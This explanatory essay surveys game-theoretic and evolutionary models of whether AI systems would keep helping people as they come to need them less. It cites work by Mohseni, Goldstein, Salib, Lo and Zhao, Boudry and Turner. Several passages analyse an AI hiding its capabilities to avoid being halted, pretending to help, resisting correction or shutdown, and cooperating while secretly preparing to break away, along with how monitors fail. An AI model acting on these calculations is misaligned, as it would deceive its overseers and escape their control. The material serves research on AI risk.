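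Competition among AIs helps people more, because AIs that bid against each other for human help raise its price. But no AI will pay more than the help is worth to it, so the human share can't exceed 1 − *θ*. At *θ* = 0.9, even a hundred competing AIs would offer no more than 0.1.

Need therefore protects people best if they control something that the AI can't get elsewhere, or if the people who supply what it needs act together. In Mohseni's computed example, 5 per cent of the population controls such a chokepoint, such as computing and its supply chain. This group stays above its pre-AI level without any alignment until *θ* reaches 0.92. The rest of the population needs an alignment of 0.81 to do the same when *θ* is only 0.5. The gap comes from assuming that the rest have less bargaining power and would lose more in a conflict. If they matched the small group on both, they would need no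 alignment at *θ* = 0.5.

This matters even if AI remains a tool and never acts on aims of its own. In that case, Mohseni treats the people who control it as the other party, and alignment means how much they care about everyone else. In a related argument that Mohseni summarises, Jan Kulveit and colleagues claimed in 2025 that states, economies and cultures have served human interests partly because they relied on human labour and thought. A government that needs taxpayers, soldiers and clerks has a reason to keep them healthy and reasonably content, and it would lose that reason if AI could fight its wars and run its offices.

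Mohseni supports this with research by Michael Ross on oil and democracy, which suggests that states are less accountable to their citizens when they depend little on taxing them. The comparison is useful but imperfect, since Norway was a democracy before it found oil and remained one afterwards. Institutions built while a state needs its citizens can therefore outlast that need. Kulveit and colleagues give a reason to expect such institutions to weaken, but the evidence from oil states doesn't show that they must.

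### How much a machine would have to care

Once *θ* reaches 1, an AI that doesn't care about people gains nothing by paying them. If people have no effective threat either, they can stay better off than before only if the AI is aligned with them. An AI with alignment *α* gives weight *α* to people's payoff and 1 − *α* to its own output. It will leave them better off than before only if

*α* > *κx*ₕ / (*κx*ₕ + 0.63)

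The formula compares what the AI gives up with what people gain. An AI with a capability of 10 gives up 2 units of output when it leaves people a fifth of the resources, and this brings their payoff to 0.63. The AI must therefore value a unit of human payoff more than three times as highly as a unit of its own output, so *α* must be at least 0.76. If the AI also has almost all the bargaining power, it needs to be somewhat more aligned, because it will then leave people only the share it likes best.

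| Capability (*κ*) | Least alignment required | Alignment required if the AI has almost all the bargaining power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| 100 | 0.97 | 0.98 |

These numbers are illustrative and would change with the units of either payoff. The trend doesn't depend on the units, but it does depend on human productivity staying at 5 while capability rises. If productivity grows as fast as capability, people need an ever smaller share, and the minimum alignment required stays at 0.24.

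The result that people need an almost perfectly aligned AI therefore holds only if the AI's use for extra resources grows without limit relative to people's. Mohseni calls this the premise of insatiable goals and doesn't claim to have proved it. In the tests where the AI was highly independent and had high bargaining power, and where conflict would badly harm people, the median alignment required was 0.98 if the value of the AI's goal grew with its capability and 0.51 if it didn't. An AI with modest goals would still need to care about people, though much less than one with insatiable goals.

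Mohseni's wider conclusion, that partnership can't replace alignment, also depends on assumptions about what happens as AI becomes more capable, none of which follows from the model. The most important is that people lose leverage, because AI depends on them less and the harm they can do becomes small compared with what AI can produce. Mohseni also assumes that AI gains bargaining power and that people have more to lose from conflict.

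The main reason to expect AI to depend less on people is that it might learn to do all human work while robots take over the supply chain for computing. Mohseni allows that new tasks for people might keep appearing, in which case the dependence need not end. A defender of the complementarity argument can therefore accept all the mathematics and maintain that *θ* will stay low. Bargaining theory can't settle whether it will, because that depends on chip factories, power stations and robots.

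### Why the two sides might not reach a deal

While Mohseni mostly asks what an agreement would be worth to people, the philosopher Simon Goldstein asks in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* whether people and AI would reach one. He considers AI with roughly human-level power and goals that conflict with ours, and starts from a standard argument that war is wasteful. If each side has an even chance of winning everything and fighting would destroy a fifth of it, each can expect 0.4 of the original total from war, so any peaceful split that gives each side more than that is better for both.

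This argument fails if the two sides disagree about who would win. If each thinks it has a 70 per cent chance, each expects 0.56 from war, and no split of the whole can give both that much. Goldstein thinks such disagreements are especially likely between people and AI, because they have never fought and nobody can work out an AI's chance of victory from its score on a multiple-choice test. Both sides may also bluff, and people who assume AI will always be docile may see no need to bargain with it.

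Mohseni adds that AI may have a reason to hide its abilities. If people would halt a highly capable AI as soon as they recognised how capable it was, the AI does better by appearing weaker, unless people are likely enough to catch it or hiding has large enough drawbacks. This applies even to an AI that cares about people, as long as it values continuing to operate, so in the model people cannot infer from concealment whether an AI is aligned.

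Even if both sides know the odds, they may be unable to trust a deal when one side is growing stronger. Suppose people and an AI have one unit of resources to divide each year for ten years. If people fight in the first year with an even chance of winning, and war destroys a fifth of everything, they can expect 4 units. If they wait a year, the AI's chance of winning rises to 90 per cent. The AI could then expect 0.72 units a year from fighting, so it would give people at most 0.28. Even if it gave them everything in the first year, they would end up with about 3.5 units. They would therefore do better to fight immediately, although an equal split that lasted all ten years would give each side 5.

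Mohseni studies a milder version, in which people can halt the development of more capable AI instead of fighting it. They halt if they expect the later deal to be worse for them than the present one, even when some later division would have made both sides better off. In one set of worked cases, people halted wastefully in 65 per cent of the possible later situations if the AI didn't care about them. With an alignment of 0.8, the figure rose to 86 per cent, because people did better in the first period and so had more to lose. It fell to zero only when alignment was just above 0.995. An AI that cares about people a good deal, but not enough, could therefore make them more reluctant to let it advance.

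A binding promise by the AI would solve this problem. But Mohseni points out that it would have to bind a party that might later outwit whoever enforced it, so the best time to arrange it is while people still have leverage. Goldstein also points out that some of the most important deals would themselves change the balance of power. An AI that agreed to an off switch would become weaker, and people who agreed to let an AI improve itself would face a stronger rival at the next negotiation.

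If fighting broke out, Goldstein thinks it might be unusually hard to limit. Human enemies have sometimes spared each other's cities because both had cities to lose. AI may have no cities or civilians, and its data centres may be inside human cities. He suggests giving AI its own territory, perhaps in Antarctica. He also suggests reviving an old idea from nuclear deterrence by publishing a list of which computer cluster would be lost in exchange for each human city. His more conventional proposals include measuring AI's abilities better, limiting how fast they grow, trading with it and giving it a part in democratic politics.

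Avoiding war doesn't guarantee people a good life, though. Suppose the AI is 95 per cent likely to win and war would destroy a tenth of everything. People would accept any share above 4.5 per cent, and the AI would offer up to 14.5 per cent. If people need 20 per cent to live as well as they did before AI, every deal that prevents the war leaves them worse off.

### Less needed, but less in the way

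In *Consider granting AIs freedom* and the discussion below it, Matthew Barnett (2024) is more hopeful about what happens when people lose their influence. He accepts that AI could then harm them more easily, but thinks it would also have less reason to. He observes that few people today see hunter-gatherers as an obstacle to their plans, but that people might if hunter-gatherers ran the world's major governments.

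Mohseni partly agrees. If an AI can get everything it wants without taking anything that people have, people keep their pre-AI standard of living even when bargaining fails and the partnership ends. But they can end up worse off if the AI also wants their land, energy or materials and can outbid them, as in Smith's exception for energy. Hunter-gatherers lost most of their land to farmers who wanted it, even though the hunter-gatherers were no threat.

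Barnett anticipates a similar objection, that people resemble the wild animals that die when someone clears a forest. He replies that people can negotiate and keep agreements, and that they might enhance their own abilities enough to stay relevant. He also thinks AIs may adopt norms that protect weaker agents, because each AI can expect newer ones to overtake it, much as young people respect the old partly because they'll be old one day.

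The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, answering Barnett, doubts that such norms would hold. He argues that most people want to fit in with those around them and will punish cheats even when doing so harms them. If AIs lacked this motive, rules would last only as long as someone had the power to enforce them, and the enforcers might cheat too. Barnett thinks that culture explains more of this behaviour than biology does, and that AIs facing similar problems might therefore learn similar habits.

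Byrnes also gives a grim, extreme example of a bargain that benefits both sides. AIs that could safely wipe out humanity might offer people a painless death in exchange for not resisting. People would prefer that to a painful death, and the AIs would avoid a fight. The offer can be this bad because what people get from a bargain depends on their disagreement point, which is the outcome if no deal is reached.

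Barnett replies that even extortion probably wouldn't leave people worse off than if AI had never existed, because AI would create so much new wealth. An increase in total wealth doesn't guarantee this. In the river example, the village and the company produce 120 together, compared with the 100 that the village caught alone, and the villagers still lose. But Barnett's claim depends on the size of the increase. In a comment below *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, he points out that people could have less than 1 per cent of the world's income and still live very well. In Mohseni's model, 1 per cent of the resources is enough if AI makes them a hundred times as productive in human hands. The AI would still need a reason to leave people that 1 per cent, but it would be giving up very little.

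Mohseni accepts that satisfying people takes few resources if they care only about consumption. But many people also want to be able to correct an AI that goes wrong, and an AI that cares about its own goal has a reason to resist correction. Suppose people value control as much as consumption, no amount of consumption makes up for losing all control, and the AI has almost all the bargaining power. If the value of the AI's goal has a fixed maximum and the AI has reached it, the AI needs an alignment of at least 0.17 to accept a 10 per cent chance of correction, and at least 0.67 if correction is certain. More effective oversight raises these thresholds, but greater capability doesn't.

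### Contracts, property and law

Barnett drew on a proposal by Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib. Their paper *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that AIs should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. The law currently treats an AI as its owner's property, so the owner may switch it off if its goals differ from theirs. An AI that expects this has a reason to strike first, and people who expect that have a reason to strike before it does. The payoffs in the paper's model, with people's listed first, are as follows.

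| | AI attacks | AI leaves people alone |
|---|---|---|
| People attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| People leave AI alone | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

The two sides are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and end up with 1,000 each when they could have had 3,000 each.

A contract not to fight wouldn't solve the problem, since no court would be left to hear the case if one side destroyed the other. But courts could enforce small deals, such as computing time in return for a new vaccine. Salib and Goldstein suppose that each trade gives each side 3 units. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned more than the 5,000 units it could have gained from a successful surprise attack.

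Trade reduces the temptation to attack but doesn't remove the fear of being attacked. A side that expects an attack still gets 1,000 by fighting and nothing by continuing to trade, so mutual attack remains a stable outcome. Trade also has to last long enough. If each trade had more than a 6 in 10,000 chance of being the last, the expected gain would fall short of 5,000. That may not be a serious problem in an economy with billions of trades, but it would be for two sides that expected their relationship to break down soon.

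Mohseni objects that the gains from trading with people shrink as AI comes to need them less. If each trade brought the AI 0.003 units instead of 3, the AI would need about 1.7 million trades to match the value of an attack. *AGI & War* points out that the powerful now have reason to trade with the weak because people contribute most of the economy's value. Salib and Goldstein expect comparative advantage to keep people useful for longer than many assume, but they exclude the most powerful AIs from their argument because these "may simply not need anything from humans".

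Guive Assadi offers a version of the proposal that could work even then. In the AXRP podcast episode *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), he argues that AIs that relied on the property system wouldn't rob or kill people, because that would undermine the whole system. His essay *The case for AI property rights* gives the example of an AI that wants only paperclips. It could work, invest its wages and buy paperclips, and a revolution would put its savings at risk. On this account, AIs' need for secure property protects even people who have nothing to sell.

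This is probably the best argument that rights could protect people who are no longer needed, but it requires AIs to believe that robbing people would endanger their own property. The European colonists who took Native American land still enforced property rights among themselves. AIs might also rob people while respecting one another's property, because the line between people and machines is easy to draw. They would have more to fear if each thought it might be robbed next, for instance because newer AIs could treat older ones as the older ones had treated people.

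In *Prefer Law to Values*, Hanson (2009) explains why he relies on law by imagining a pensioner who retires abroad. The pensioner cares more about whether the locals will respect his property than about whether they share his values. Hanson thinks people could prosper among far more capable machines if the machines used the same law to keep the peace among themselves and with people. In *Chalmers Reply #2*, he adds that enforcing contracts between older and younger generations looks much easier than proving that every future AI will have good values.

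One reader of the earlier essay replied that such a law would also have to stop any one group from seizing power. A pensioner abroad can rely on courts and police, whose officers may well have parents on pensions. Mohseni asks who would enforce the law once people had no leverage. If another AI enforced it, people would be safe only if that AI cared enough about them to do so. If a built-in constraint made the AIs obey the law, that would itself be a form of alignment. In both cases, people would again have to trust a machine's values.

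## Whether natural selection favours machines that help people

There are many AI systems, and people copy, fund and retire them all the time, whereas bargaining models mostly treat AI as a single party with fixed values. If a company runs a million copies of one version and shuts down another, the first version's habits become more common, whether or not it has any wish to survive. Similarly, a chain letter doesn't want anything, but one that threatens bad luck to anyone who breaks the chain will probably get copied more than one that doesn't.

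Natural selection needs only that things differ, that the differences affect how many copies get made, and that copies resemble their originals. It creates a difficulty for the argument that machines will help people because machines need people. An AI that spends part of its earnings on public health has less left for new chips. If healthier people then make more chips for every AI, a rival that spent nothing on public health benefits too, and grows faster than the AI that paid for it.

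### Help as insurance

Lo and Zhao look for a benefit that only helpful AI would receive, and find one in recovery from failures. Their model follows lineages of AI, such as all the copies of one model family, through cycles of training and deployment that each last a few months to a year. In each cycle, a copy either uses some of its resources to serve people or uses all of them to make more copies. They call the first behaviour aligned and the second self-directed, so alignment here describes what an AI does, whatever its aims. A lineage's aligned share, *f*, is the fraction of its copies that help people.

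Copies in a lineage share software, data centres and power supplies, so one fault can disable them all. If people then repair the copies that helped them before other machines, a lineage that helps people grows somewhat more slowly in normal years but is more likely to recover after a failure.

Suppose a failure comes one year in five, and *f* is the share of a lineage's copies that help people. In a normal year the lineage multiplies by 2 − 0.5*f*, so it doubles if no copies help and grows by half if they all do. In a failure year it multiplies by 0.1 + 0.7*f*, so it loses nine-tenths of its copies if none help and a fifth if they all do. In a second case, the lineage can restore most of its copies by itself and people can give each one less help, so it multiplies by 0.6 + 0.2*f* in a failure year. The table shows how many copies a lineage of 100 would have after four normal years and one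 failure.

| Aligned share | Failure-year growth 0.1 + 0.7*f* | Failure-year growth 0.6 + 0.2*f* |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 160 | 960 |
| 0.69 | 437 | 554 |
| 1 | 405 | 405 |

The best aligned share is about 0.69 when recovery depends on people and 0 when the lineage can recover mostly by itself. In the first case, a purely self-directed lineage multiplies by 1.62 in an average year, compared with 1.36 for one that always helps, but it ends up with fewer copies because a single failure wipes out most of its gains.

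Lo and Zhao's general formula for long-run growth, in the case where people help only after failures, is

*I*(*f*) = *p* log[*h*ₐ + (1 − *s*)*h*ₚ + (2*s* − 1)*h*ₚ*f*] + (1 − *p*) log[*m*(1 − *cf*)]

where *p* is the chance of a failure in each cycle, *m* is the growth of a self-directed copy in a normal cycle, and *c* is the fraction of that growth that a copy gives up by helping. After a failure, the lineage's own efforts leave *h*ₐ copies for each one it had, and a copy that people choose to restore leaves *h*ₚ more. People restore a helpful copy with probability *s* and a self-directed copy with probability 1 − *s*, so *s* measures how accurately they reward help. The first column of the table uses *p* = 0.2, *m* = 2, *c* = 0.25, *h*ₐ = 0, *h*ₚ = 0.9 and *s* = 8/9.

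The aligned share that maximises growth is

*f*\* = *p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)[(1 − *s*) + *h*ₐ/*h*ₚ] / (2*s* − 1)

or the nearest value between 0 and 1 if the formula gives something outside that range. Helping is worth more when failures are common and help is cheap. It is worth less when people restore the wrong copies, and when the lineage can restore itself.

### How accurate people must be, and how dependent the machines

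If people reward helpful systems too inaccurately, alignment disappears. It survives only if

*s* > [(1 − *p*)*c*(1 + *h*ₐ/*h*ₚ) + *p*] / [(1 − *p*)*c* + 2*p*]

In the example where AI can't restore itself, people must direct their help correctly more than two-thirds of the time. They must be much more accurate if failures are rarer. If a failure came only once in 50 cycles and helping people reduced normal growth by a tenth, people would need to direct their help correctly about 86 per cent of the time.

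The other threshold limits how far a lineage can restore itself before alignment disappears. Alignment survives only if

*h*ₐ/*h*ₚ < (2*s* − 1)*p* / [(1 − *p*)*c*] − (1 − *s*)

If everything else in the example stays the same, a lineage that can restore half its copies still does best with an aligned share of 0.11, and that share falls to zero when the lineage can restore 60 per cent. In the second column of the table, human help has also shrunk from 0.9 to about 0.26 per copy, so alignment would disappear once the lineage could restore about 17 per cent of its copies, and it can restore about 57 per cent. With one failure in 50 cycles, alignment disappears once self-restoration reaches about a fifth of what people can provide, even if people never make a mistake.

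These thresholds assume that copies act independently, so some copies in a lineage can help while others don't. Lo and Zhao also consider lineages whose copies all do the same thing in each cycle. A mixture then provides no insurance, and selection favours either full alignment or none. In the example, selection stops favouring full alignment once a lineage can restore about 22 per cent of its copies. This figure may be more realistic for copies of a single model, since they can easily behave alike.

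A lineage could also protect itself, for example by building backup data centres. Selection favours whichever form of protection restores more copies per unit of growth given up. Once backups do even slightly better than human goodwill on this measure, the optimal aligned share drops straight to zero.

Alignment can disappear even if the technology never changes. Suppose a lineage can restore a tenth of its copies, and people's help initially adds 0.9 copies for each one they choose to restore. The best aligned share is then 0.57. If the number of AI systems grows sixfold while people can do no more repairs in total, the help available per copy falls to 0.15, and the best share falls to zero. Lo and Zhao call this dilution. It lasts only if AI can keep growing without human help. This lineage could, because doubling four times and then losing nine-tenths of its copies would still leave it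 60 per cent larger. Otherwise, failures would repeatedly reduce AI's numbers and alignment might return. Dilution also affects help such as replacement parts, which every damaged server needs separately, more than help such as a software patch, which can repair any number of copies.

A defender of the complementarity argument can reply that people reward useful machines without waiting for a failure, which Lo and Zhao also allow for. If people also give the copies they favour a reward *B*, measured as a fraction of normal growth, selection favours full alignment whenever (2*s* − 1)*B* is at least *c*. In the example, a reward of about a third of normal growth would be enough even if failures were rare. Customers already pay for AI that is useful to them, so this may be the model's most hopeful result. But they pay for what they want, which can include an addictive app as well as a good doctor,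 and the reward protects people only if it goes to systems that benefit them.

### Who pays for the checking

Rewarding the right AI systems takes work. Suppose one town audits its systems before repairing them, while the next town repairs whatever is cheapest to fix. If the audits make AI behave better everywhere, they are a public good, because both towns benefit from them but only one pays. Lo and Zhao show that if everyone shares the benefits equally, the number of people who check AI systems grows more slowly than the number who don't, until hardly anyone checks and alignment disappears.

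Checking can sustain itself if the people who check keep some of the benefit, but only once enough people do it. A few careful towns wouldn't change which lineages grow fastest, so they would be checking without getting better AI in return.

The model treats checking as a trait that people inherit, which leaves out the usual solution of taxing everyone and hiring inspectors, as cities do to check restaurants. Lo and Zhao acknowledge that institutions could change the result, so the result is better evidence that people need such institutions than that checking will die out.

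### Some help may be too little

Selection favours the aligned share that is best for AI's growth, and people may need more than that. In Lo and Zhao's model, helpful AI activity makes the human population grow faster and self-directed activity makes it grow more slowly. Both effects get stronger as AI becomes more abundant relative to people. If there is no limit to how strong they become, and AI can outgrow people without their help, people survive only if the aligned share is greater than

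*β*₋ / (*β*₊ + *β*₋)

where *β*₋ is the harm from a unit of self-directed activity and *β*₊ the benefit from a unit of aligned activity. If the harm is twice the benefit, two-thirds of copies have to help. A lineage that can restore a tenth of its copies, with an aligned share of 0.57, falls short of this even without dilution. The human population would shrink towards zero although most copies were still helping.

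Lo and Zhao tested how demanding this requirement is by trying 400,000 combinations of parameters in which AI couldn't restore itself and people gave no rewards in normal times. Selection favoured some alignment in 7.9 per cent of them, but more than the required share in only 2.4 per cent. With a normal-time reward of 20 per cent, that 2.4 per cent rose to 36.4 per cent. These percentages aren't probabilities of survival, because nobody knows the true values of the parameters, but they show how much normal-time rewards matter.

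Luck can also matter. In one set of 1,000 simulations, people's ability to repair AI increased with their numbers. Every run started from the same conditions, but people secured enough alignment within ten human generations in 52 per cent of them. In the two runs that Lo and Zhao describe in detail, early failures helped people by slowing the growth of AI while the human population was still expanding.

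The outlook is better if AI can't restore itself at all. Lo and Zhao prove that such AI can't drive the human population to zero, provided that people's ability to repair it falls with their numbers. When people become scarce, each failure destroys more of the AI, which reduces the harm it does and lets people recover. In one simulation, only 20 per cent of AI copies helped people, who needed 32 per cent to do so. The human population fell, the AI population collapsed after it, and then both grew again.

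This supports Butler's idea that dependence would restrain the machines, but people could still suffer enormous losses before they recovered. The model also leaves out a catastrophe that a few systems could cause all at once, because it ties the harm AI does to how abundant AI is.

### Penalties for systems that don't help

Mohseni approaches selection through penalties. In this model, an aligned variant leaves people a share *x*ₐ of its resources, a misaligned variant leaves them nothing, and each grows in proportion to what it keeps. Monitors catch a misaligned variant with probability *q* and take away a fraction *σ* of its resources. Misaligned variants spread if

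*σq* < *x*ₐ

Suppose aligned variants leave 20 per cent of their resources for people, and monitors catch half of the misaligned variants. If those caught lose 30 per cent of what they have, the expected penalty is 15 per cent. This is less than the 20 per cent that aligned variants give up, so misaligned variants spread. If those caught lose half of what they have, the expected penalty is 25 per cent and misaligned variants die out. Any loss counts as a penalty, including the loss of customers or a developer's decision to retire the variant.

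If the monitors are AI systems drawn from the population they monitor, detection gets worse as misaligned variants spread. In the example with the larger penalty, misaligned variants die out if they start below a fifth of the population and take over if they start above that share.

One very caring AI can't make up for the others indefinitely. Mohseni shows that when several AIs care about people to different degrees, each would prefer that another AI provide for people's welfare. The most caring ones do so, which leaves them less to invest in growth. If any AI with resources cares too little, the share that people receive eventually falls to or below what they need to live as well as they did before AI.

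### Mitochondria and the protist that lost one

Some biological partnerships between very unequal parties have lasted far longer than any human institution. Mitochondria, which supply energy to most complex cells, descend from bacteria that came to live inside other cells. They remain there today, although the host cells are vastly larger.

Mohseni answers that hosts keep mitochondria because they still need what mitochondria do. Most mitochondrial genes have also moved into the host's nucleus, which puts the host in control. A host that no longer needs its mitochondria can lose them, as happened in *Monocercomonoides*, a single-celled organism that lives in the guts of animals. *The curious case of vanishing mitochondria* reports that a search of its sequenced genome found no mitochondrial proteins.

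Some of a cell's proteins need clusters of iron and sulphur to work, and mitochondria normally help to build these clusters. *Iron–sulfur clusters* explains that *Monocercomonoides* builds them with a different system, known from bacteria, that works outside mitochondria. It also has enzymes that release energy from sugar without oxygen. Once the cell had another way to build the clusters, it could do without the mitochondrion, its old partner.

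Complete loss of mitochondria seems to have happened very rarely. *Genomics of Preaxostyla Flagellates Illuminates the Path Towards the Loss of Mitochondria* confirms it in three related species, but traces it to a single event about 100 million years ago. Other organisms that live with little oxygen have kept shrunken versions of their mitochondria. According to *Comparative analysis of mitochondrial proteomes across the tree of life*, these remnants tend to keep the same few functions, including making iron–sulphur clusters. A partner can therefore lose most of its functions and still survive because of one that remains.

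The rarity of this loss in nature gives defenders of partnership some support, but it is weak evidence of how long machines would go on needing people. Engineers are deliberately working to replace human labour, whereas *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondria without any plan to replace them.

Domesticated animals are another example of a lasting but unequal relationship. They live on their owners' terms, and their numbers can collapse when something else does their work, as happened to horses after engines arrived. Mohseni points out that people would be the domesticated partner in a world run by more capable AI, which isn't what those hoping for a partnership want.

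### Breeding or wild selection

At present, though, people choose which AI systems to develop further. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that competition would produce selfish AI, because AI systems already meet the conditions for natural selection. In *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AI meets the minimal conditions but deny that selfishness follows. Selection in the wild mostly works through small, undirected variations. Developers can redesign a system completely, borrow ideas from competitors and predict some of the effects of a change. They can also select for docility, as animal breeders do. Boudry and Friederich agree that the danger would be grave if AI systems began to reproduce without human supervision, which they call "going feral".

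In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry grants that selection works as well on computers as it does on living things. He and his critics mainly disagree about how close AI is to escaping its breeders. The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels argue that breeding is becoming less controlled, since anyone can copy and modify a model once its developer publishes it. They also object that AI developers select for intelligence, which affects whether people can control an AI, unlike the traits animal breeders usually select for, such as fur colour or milk.

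Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, replies that selection by many breeders with different tastes is still breeding, and that no central authority planned the breeds of dogs either. On intelligence, he points out that chess programs have become far better than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control. This is a weak test, because a chess program can only choose moves, whereas developers now select AI agents for their ability to carry out long tasks with many tools.

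Breeders can also select only for traits they can observe. Lo and Zhao give an example in which helping people reduces a system's growth by a tenth, pretending to help reduces it by 15 per cent, and evaluators misjudge one system in ten. Genuinely helpful systems grow fastest only if the penalty for being judged unhelpful is between about 12 and 56 per cent of a system's growth. If the penalty is weaker, openly self-directed systems grow fastest, and if it is stronger, pretenders do, because evaluators sometimes punish honest systems by mistake but never catch pretenders.

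Helpfulness bred into AI may not last once people stop selecting for it, either. Lo and Zhao calculate that if helping reduces growth by 5 per cent in each AI generation and people stop rewarding it, the number of fully helpful systems falls by about 92 per cent relative to self-directed ones over 50 generations, which could take as little as one human generation. A reader of Boudry's essay observed that feral dogs still wag their tails and lick people, so AI no longer under human control might also keep some of its docility. But AI generations are much shorter than dog generations, so that docility might not last long.

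Boudry expects that some AI will eventually go feral, by accident or through malice. It would be very hard to eradicate, he argues, because whatever survived each attempt would be better at evading the next. He still doubts that this would end in catastrophe. Computer viruses and antivirus software have competed for decades without either side winning, and he expects domesticated AI to hunt down the feral kind. This defence depends on the domesticated AI remaining reliable. If it came from the same population as the systems it hunted, Mohseni's tipping point would apply to it too, and it would become less reliable as misaligned systems spread.

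## Whether most goals give a machine reason to seek independence

Machines that don't help people can spread without having spreading as a goal. But a machine that plans might work out whether it would do better with or without people. The answer depends on its goals, and nobody can know the goals of a machine that doesn't exist yet. Still, some researchers think the answer would be much the same for almost any goal.

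An instrumental reason is a reason to do something that serves a further goal. Someone who wants to cure malaria and someone who wants a yacht both have an instrumental reason to raise money. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that very different final goals give reason to pursue the same means. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) names the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom as the thesis's main advocates. Omohundro wrote *The Basic AI Drives* in 2008, and Bostrom developed the thesis in 2012. Both expected an intelligent machine to try to survive, keep its goals, improve itself and acquire resources.

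Survival is useful because, as Stuart Russell points out, a dead robot can't fetch the coffee. Keeping its goals also helps a machine achieve them. If a machine wanted as many paperclips as possible and someone altered it to want as few as possible, the altered machine might be content, but there would be fewer paperclips, so the original machine has a reason to prevent the change. Even a harmless goal can require a lot of resources. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky imagined a machine that turned the whole planet, including its people, into computers to prove a theorem.

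Bostrom added that intelligence is compatible with more or less any final goal. If he is right, people can't count on a clever machine to have kind goals, but they may still be able to predict some of what it will do.

### Counting options

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) formalized and proved part of the thesis in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. A small decision tree shows the idea. A machine can switch itself off, or it can stay on and then choose between two outcomes, A and B. If it values one of the three results (off, A or B) at 3, another at 2 and the last at 1, there are six ways to assign these values.

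| Value of being off | Value of A | Value of B | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Switch off |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Switch off |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Stay on |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Stay on |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Stay on |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Stay on |

Staying on is best in four cases out of six, simply because it leads to two of the three outcomes.

The theorem generalises this to any assignment of rewards to states of the world. If one choice opens up a copy of everything that another choice opens up, and the two lead to separate parts of the world, then among all the ways of shuffling the rewards between states, at least as many favour the first choice as favour the second. Turner and colleagues define power as the average value a machine could obtain across many possible goals. If the value of each outcome is a random number between 0 and 1, a machine that is off gets 1/2 on average, while one that can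 pick the better of A and B gets 2/3.

A running machine can usually end up in many different states, but one that has been shut down stays off. Turner and colleagues conclude that machines that maximise their average reward over unlimited time tend to avoid shutdown. In Pac-Man, for instance, most ways of assigning rewards make it better to avoid the ghosts, though hardly any of them resemble the game's real scoring.

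The proof assumes that the machine always makes the best possible choice, that it can see what state the world is in, and that there are finitely many states. It also counts every shuffle equally. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, later relaxed the first assumption to cover a wide range of less perfect decision-makers. But Turner and colleagues say their results don't prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power, and they only conjecture that very patient machines would gather resources at other agents' expense.

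They also show that keeping options open can mean taking a longer route. For example, one road might lead to three towns and a shorter road to only two of them. A traveller who is equally likely to want any of the towns will do better on the shorter road two times out of three. Working with people might be like taking the shorter road. If it is a quick way to achieve most of the goals a machine could have, independence could offer more options and still be the wrong choice for most goals.

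### Why a partner is a risk

A machine that wants to survive also has reason to want independence from anyone who could prevent it from surviving. Suppose a machine has a project that will take ten years, and people supply its electricity. If there is a 5 per cent chance each year that they will cut it off, the machine has only about a 60 per cent chance of finishing. The risk is the same whether the project is to plant a forest or to calculate digits of pi. People who can retrain the machine pose a similar risk, because it won't finish the project if it stops wanting to. A machine with its own power station and code that nobody else could alter would face neither risk.

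But dependence also gives the machine a reason to cooperate. If a quarrel with people raised the yearly chance of a power cut to 30 per cent, the machine would have less than a 3 per cent chance of finishing its task. While it needs their electricity, it has good reason to keep them happy, but also a reason to build its own power station.

Whether it should break away depends on what it would gain, what it would lose and how likely it is to succeed. A machine that maximises expected value should do so only if

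*pI* + (1 − *p*)*F* > *C*

where *p* is the chance of success, *I* is the value of independence to the machine, *F* is what it gets if it tries and fails, and *C* is the value of continued partnership. If *I* is greater than *F*, this means that *p* must be greater than (*C* − *F*)/(*I* − *F*).

| Situation | *I* | *F* | *C* | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence is worth much more than partnership | 100 | 0 | 60 | More than 60% |
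| Losing human inputs halves the value of independence | 50 | 0 | 60 | Breaking away never pays |
| Partnership already gives the machine almost everything | 100 | 0 | 98 | More than 98% |
| People are lenient after a failed attempt | 100 | 40 | 60 | More than 33% |

The complementarity argument is mainly about the second situation. If people supply something the machine can't replace, even a guaranteed victory would leave it worse off. This protection ends once the machine can do the work itself, because *I* then goes back up to 100 and a 61 per cent chance of success is enough to give it reason to seek independence.

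In the third situation, even a machine that could manage perfectly well without people has little to gain by leaving, because partnership gives it nearly everything it wants.

Severe penalties for a failed attempt make breaking away less attractive, but only if people treat cooperative machines better. If the machine expects people to shut it down eventually whatever it does, *C* might be only 30, and a 31 per cent chance of success would be worth taking.

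### Preparing to leave and leaving

The inequality leaves out a third option, cooperating while becoming less dependent. Suppose that over two years partnership is worth 60 a year, independence is worth 100 a year, and a failed attempt leaves the machine with nothing from then on. If the chance of success is 50 per cent, breaking away now is worth 100 in total and staying for both years is worth 120. Now suppose the machine can spend 5 units in the first year on its own supplies, and this raises its chance of success in the second year to 90 per cent. Cooperating for the first year and then leaving is worth 55 + 90, or 145, and during that first year the machine would look much like a loyal partner.

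A machine can have a reason to become able to leave people without having a reason to leave. A hospital buys a generator in case the power fails, but it stays connected to the grid. Suppose partnership is worth 98 to a machine, but there is a 10 per cent chance that people will cut off its supplies and leave it with nothing. The expected value is then 88.2. If the machine gives up 3 units to build a backup that would be worth 90 in an emergency, the expected value rises to 94.2. The machine should build the backup, but it has no reason to leave while people keep supplying it, because partnership is worth more than the backup.

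The case for independence as insurance is much stronger than the case for breaking away from people. A great many goals would justify the insurance if it took few resources, but breaking away makes sense only if the machine also expects to achieve its goals better without people than with them.

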